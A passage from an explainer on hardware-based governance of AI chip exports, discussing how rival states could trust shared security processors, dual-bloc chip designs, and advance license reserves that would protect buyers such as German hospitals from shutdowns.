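Linked data centers count together, so a provider can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several sites. Data centers that already exceed it must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or risk losing access to future exports. The rule covers exports and transfers of chips, so it doesn't seem to cover renting out chips that stay in the United States. Egan and Heim's proposal might therefore still be possible from American data centers.

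### Earning a foreign buyer's trust

Aarne and Petrie discuss how rival states could come to trust the same security hardware. Using an existing commercial design would be quickest, but manufacturers often tie their security features to proprietary parts and rush them to market. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan, a security chip design, let foreign engineers examine everything.

Publication might not expose a subtle weakness, though. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that engineers from both sides work together and justify each design choice, so that hidden motives are easier to notice. This joint work matters most for tamper-proof enclosures, because engineers have fewer ways to verify a physical barrier than a program.

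Joint inspections can then confirm that the finished chips match the agreed design. The inspectors need the host country's cooperation. For example, American export officials rely on China's Commerce Ministry to arrange their checks in China. Even perfect inspections would establish only that the lock works as described, so they would protect the German hospitals from a secret shutdown but not from an open refusal to license their chips.

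If states can't agree on one trusted design, Aarne and Petrie suggest using parts from both blocs. Everything the chip sends out could pass through two security processors, one made by each bloc, and the device would lock down if their outputs differed. Several nested enclosures would protect the part that compares the outputs. The duplication might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device, as long as they believed the blocs weren't working together.

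Requiring matching outputs from two processors, one from each bloc, would stop either bloc from secretly permitting forbidden work, but it would also let either bloc stop the chip by changing its own processor's output. It would cause more accidental shutdowns too. If each processor had a one-in-1,000 chance per year of giving a wrong output, 10,000 devices would have about 20 shutdowns a year, instead of the ten expected with one processor per device.

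Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it a reason to make them strong. Aarne and Petrie would not have one bloc build the other's processors for checking operating licenses, because it could hide a flaw in them and use the flaw to restrict the other's chips.

A contract can deal with open refusals. It could limit the grounds for refusal to missing chips, failed inspections and similar breaches, explicitly exclude trade disputes, and send disagreements to an arbitrator in a third country. The seller could also deposit money in that country to compensate the buyer. But the authorizer's government could order a refusal anyway, and sellers' contracts usually excuse them when they obey such orders. A promise from the government would be better, but the government could break that too.

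Licenses delivered in advance are more dependable, because the authorizer can't recall them. If their chips keep a permanent record of used licenses, the German hospitals could hold a year's supply. In a dispute, they would then have a year to find replacements, rather than three weeks. A thief who stole all 200 chips and the stored licenses would gain a year's use of them, but 200 chips is equal to less than 0.05% of the 450,000 in the smuggling estimate that Tavenner cites.

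If a company with 100,000 chips held a year of licenses in reserve, refusing to issue it new ones would be almost useless. An authorizer could therefore offer long reserves to small, essential services and short ones to large training clusters. It would have to inspect the small services first, because a smuggler could otherwise set up dozens of fake clinics and collect a year of licenses for each.
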